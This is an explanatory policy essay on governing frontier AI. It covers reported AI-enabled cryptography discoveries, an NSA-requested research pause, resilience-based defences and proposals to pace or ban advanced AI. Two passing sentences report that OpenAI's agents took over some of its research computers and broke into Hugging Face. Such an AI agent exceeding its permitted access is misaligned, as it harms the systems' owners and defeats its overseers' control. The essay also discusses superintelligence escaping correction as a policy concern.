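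A restriction on the leading models therefore mostly delays the spread of an ability. The delay is useful if people use it to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the term "defender's window" for the limited time before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. Three months is plenty of time for a browser maker but far too little for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. There may be hardly any window for persuasion, because people can already download persuasive models.

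Governments could forbid developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of ability. This would sacrifice some benefits of open release, which Bernardi and colleagues say include faster innovation, outside scrutiny of models and a wider spread of power. They also list harms, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The strongest argument for the rule is that nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes. But the rule would bind only developers in the countries that adopted it, so it would delay the spread of dangerous models only until a developer elsewhere caught up.

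### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Much modern encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but no published method can recover the primes from a large enough product in a practical amount of time. RSA, a widely used system, relies on this difficulty. A future quantum computer could solve the problem, so governments and companies have begun moving to "post-quantum" encryption, which uses different mathematics.

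In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and don't affect the American post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Neither company has named the affected systems or published its methods.

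Both companies had told the American government. On 2 December three federal agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

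A mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm does not always let anyone read encrypted messages. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, warns against confusing a mathematical breakthrough with a cryptographic break. Suppose the best known attack on a system takes 2¹²⁸ steps and a new method cuts this to 2¹⁰⁰. Making the attack 268 million times faster would be a remarkable result, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it.

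VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials of much faster progress than anyone expected. The companies had apparently not yet cracked encryption to read messages, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

That worried the NSA, which asked them to stop. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that all three companies paused their AI-powered cryptography research. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable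 models, and were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The NSA is now considering lasting rules, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. It is unclear whether these rules would be formal legal requirements or who would enforce them.

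### For and against the pause

The best argument for a pause is that spies cannot steal a method that nobody has found. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are largely responsible for their own security, and that summer OpenAI's agents had taken over some of its research computers. A stolen method would also stay useful for years, because organisations replace encryption slowly. An executive order of June 2026 requires post-quantum protection for keys in the most important government systems by 2030 and for their digital signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and upgrading encryption cannot protect those copies.

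On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said he thought the government was right to decide who sees what, and when. His argument is about who should decide, so it would apply even if a pause were the wrong decision.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argues against slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond to a discovery, but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so if experts stop trying, there is less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can count on keeping mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Her article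 discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, although both had reportedly stopped some of the research she wants to continue. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same objection more bluntly, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

The reported figures support Goldwasser's position if the pause is long. One of Reuters' sources put the work lost at Anthropic at nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 2030 deadline is more than three years away, over 12 times that lead. Unless Chinese laboratories also stopped, a pause could protect the old encryption for only a small part of the time it remains in use. However, the 90-day figure describes AI models in general, and the NSA may have secret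 evidence that China is much further behind in cryptography.

Stopping also blocks a benefit, because the discoveries led people to improve their defences. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Google and the software community Mozilla also sped up. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight large technology companies supported a faster transition. If the laboratories had paused before they found anything, none of these organisations would have had this warning.

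Goldwasser's distinction between discovery and disclosure is weaker when a laboratory cannot keep its results secret, because each discovery then carries some risk of disclosure. The HAWK result did not raise this problem because nobody was using HAWK, so Anthropic could safely publish the attack. But a company needs good security before it looks for an attack on encryption that banks already use. This need could justify a pause of a few weeks while engineers move the work to isolated computers and reduce the number of people with access.

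The public evidence does not justify an indefinite pause. It better supports the restrictions on customers, because few customers need help breaking widely used encryption and AI companies could still do that research themselves. The proposed clearance rule would be more disruptive because these companies employ experts from many countries, and one of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Giving the NSA a first look could delay repairs, because an agency that breaks codes might be tempted to use a weakness for a while before letting anyone fix it.

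### Strengthening defences instead

The move to post-quantum encryption is an example of resilience, which Bernardi and colleagues define as a society's capacity to adapt to AI. It protects people no matter who finds a weakness in the older encryption, even a foreign laboratory beyond the reach of American rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes agility as the real measure of readiness. An agile organisation can quickly replace any encryption method that fails, so its security doesn't depend on one method lasting for ever.

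The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should rely on such defences much more than on restricting models. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They also argue that filters on a model often lack the context to recognise misuse. A marketing department and a fraudster might ask a model for the same persuasive email, but an email provider that sees the message go to 50,000 strangers from a new address has a much better chance of telling which of them sent it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

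Bernardi and colleagues divide these defences into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. They give examples for several dangers:

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Election manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to catch and prosecute attackers | Laws against interference; checks that social media accounts belong to real people |
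| Defence | AI tools that find and repair flaws | Records of where a video came from; public awareness campaigns |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Independent investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |

Some of these measures have been used before. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, though not because of AI. Backup generators keep a hospital open when a hacker, a storm or a careless engineer cuts the power, so they can be worth buying even if the AI threat turns out to be small. Measures like these also leave vaccine researchers and network defenders free to use the best models.

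The main weakness of resilience is that institutions adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The United States published its main post-quantum standards in 2024, and its agencies have until 2035 to finish adopting them, even though they already know what to install. Meanwhile, AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles in less than five months. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on AI's effects arriving slowly enough for people to respond, which may not be the case for hacking.

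Resilience also works poorly when a harm is fast and permanent. A bank can refund a stolen deposit and a country can repeat an election, but a vaccine that arrives six months into a pandemic cannot help those who have already died. Bernardi and colleagues accept that some damage may be irreversible, and they propose adaptation as a supplement to restrictions on models. Restrictions delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and the delay is useful mainly because it gives people time to build better defences.

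### Limiting AI as a whole

Other people think that controls on particular activities are too narrow. A list of dangerous activities can cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and a general-purpose model can do many things that are not on it. Filters on customers' requests do nothing about a model that acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. And if AI speeds up AI research, governments will have less time to add new dangers to their lists.

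Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed limits of this broader kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Under his plan, developers of the most capable models would have to carry out risk assessments and let outside evaluators work inside their companies to test the models. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

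A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both AI that far surpasses people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The best case for a ban is that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims might leave people no chance to correct the mistake, so they would have to stop before building it.

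A general limit sacrifices many benefits because it blocks every use at once. Suppose AI research would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. Delaying it by 90 days would result in about 25,000 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. But if the delay also cut the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Supporters and opponents could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the limit, because nobody can measure how much the delay would reduce the risk.

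General limits also vary in how hard they are to enforce. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish absolute limits, which apply to any model above a set level of ability, from limits that apply only to the most advanced models at a given time. As training gets cheaper, an absolute limit would cover more and more small companies, and one day perhaps individuals. The proposed ban is an absolute limit. The magazine Reason argued that it would criminalise AI that already exists, which is a serious objection if the "precursor" traits are common in today's models. Supporters can reply that a dangerous system is just as dangerous when a small company builds it.

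Amodei's plan covers only frontier developers, so a regulator would have few companies to watch. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic would have a say in how such rules worked. But the waiting period would apply to the leading companies, and a smaller rival could use the time to catch up.

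Foreign rivals could also use the wait to catch up. If Chinese models really are 90 days behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days would equal two-thirds to all of the American lead. The loss would be smaller than that, because researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait. But it would add up if a company had to wait after every major model and its foreign competitors never did. The plan would therefore work much better with an international agreement. Inspectors would then have to check whether a laboratory was using its newest model for research, which is hard to see from outside.
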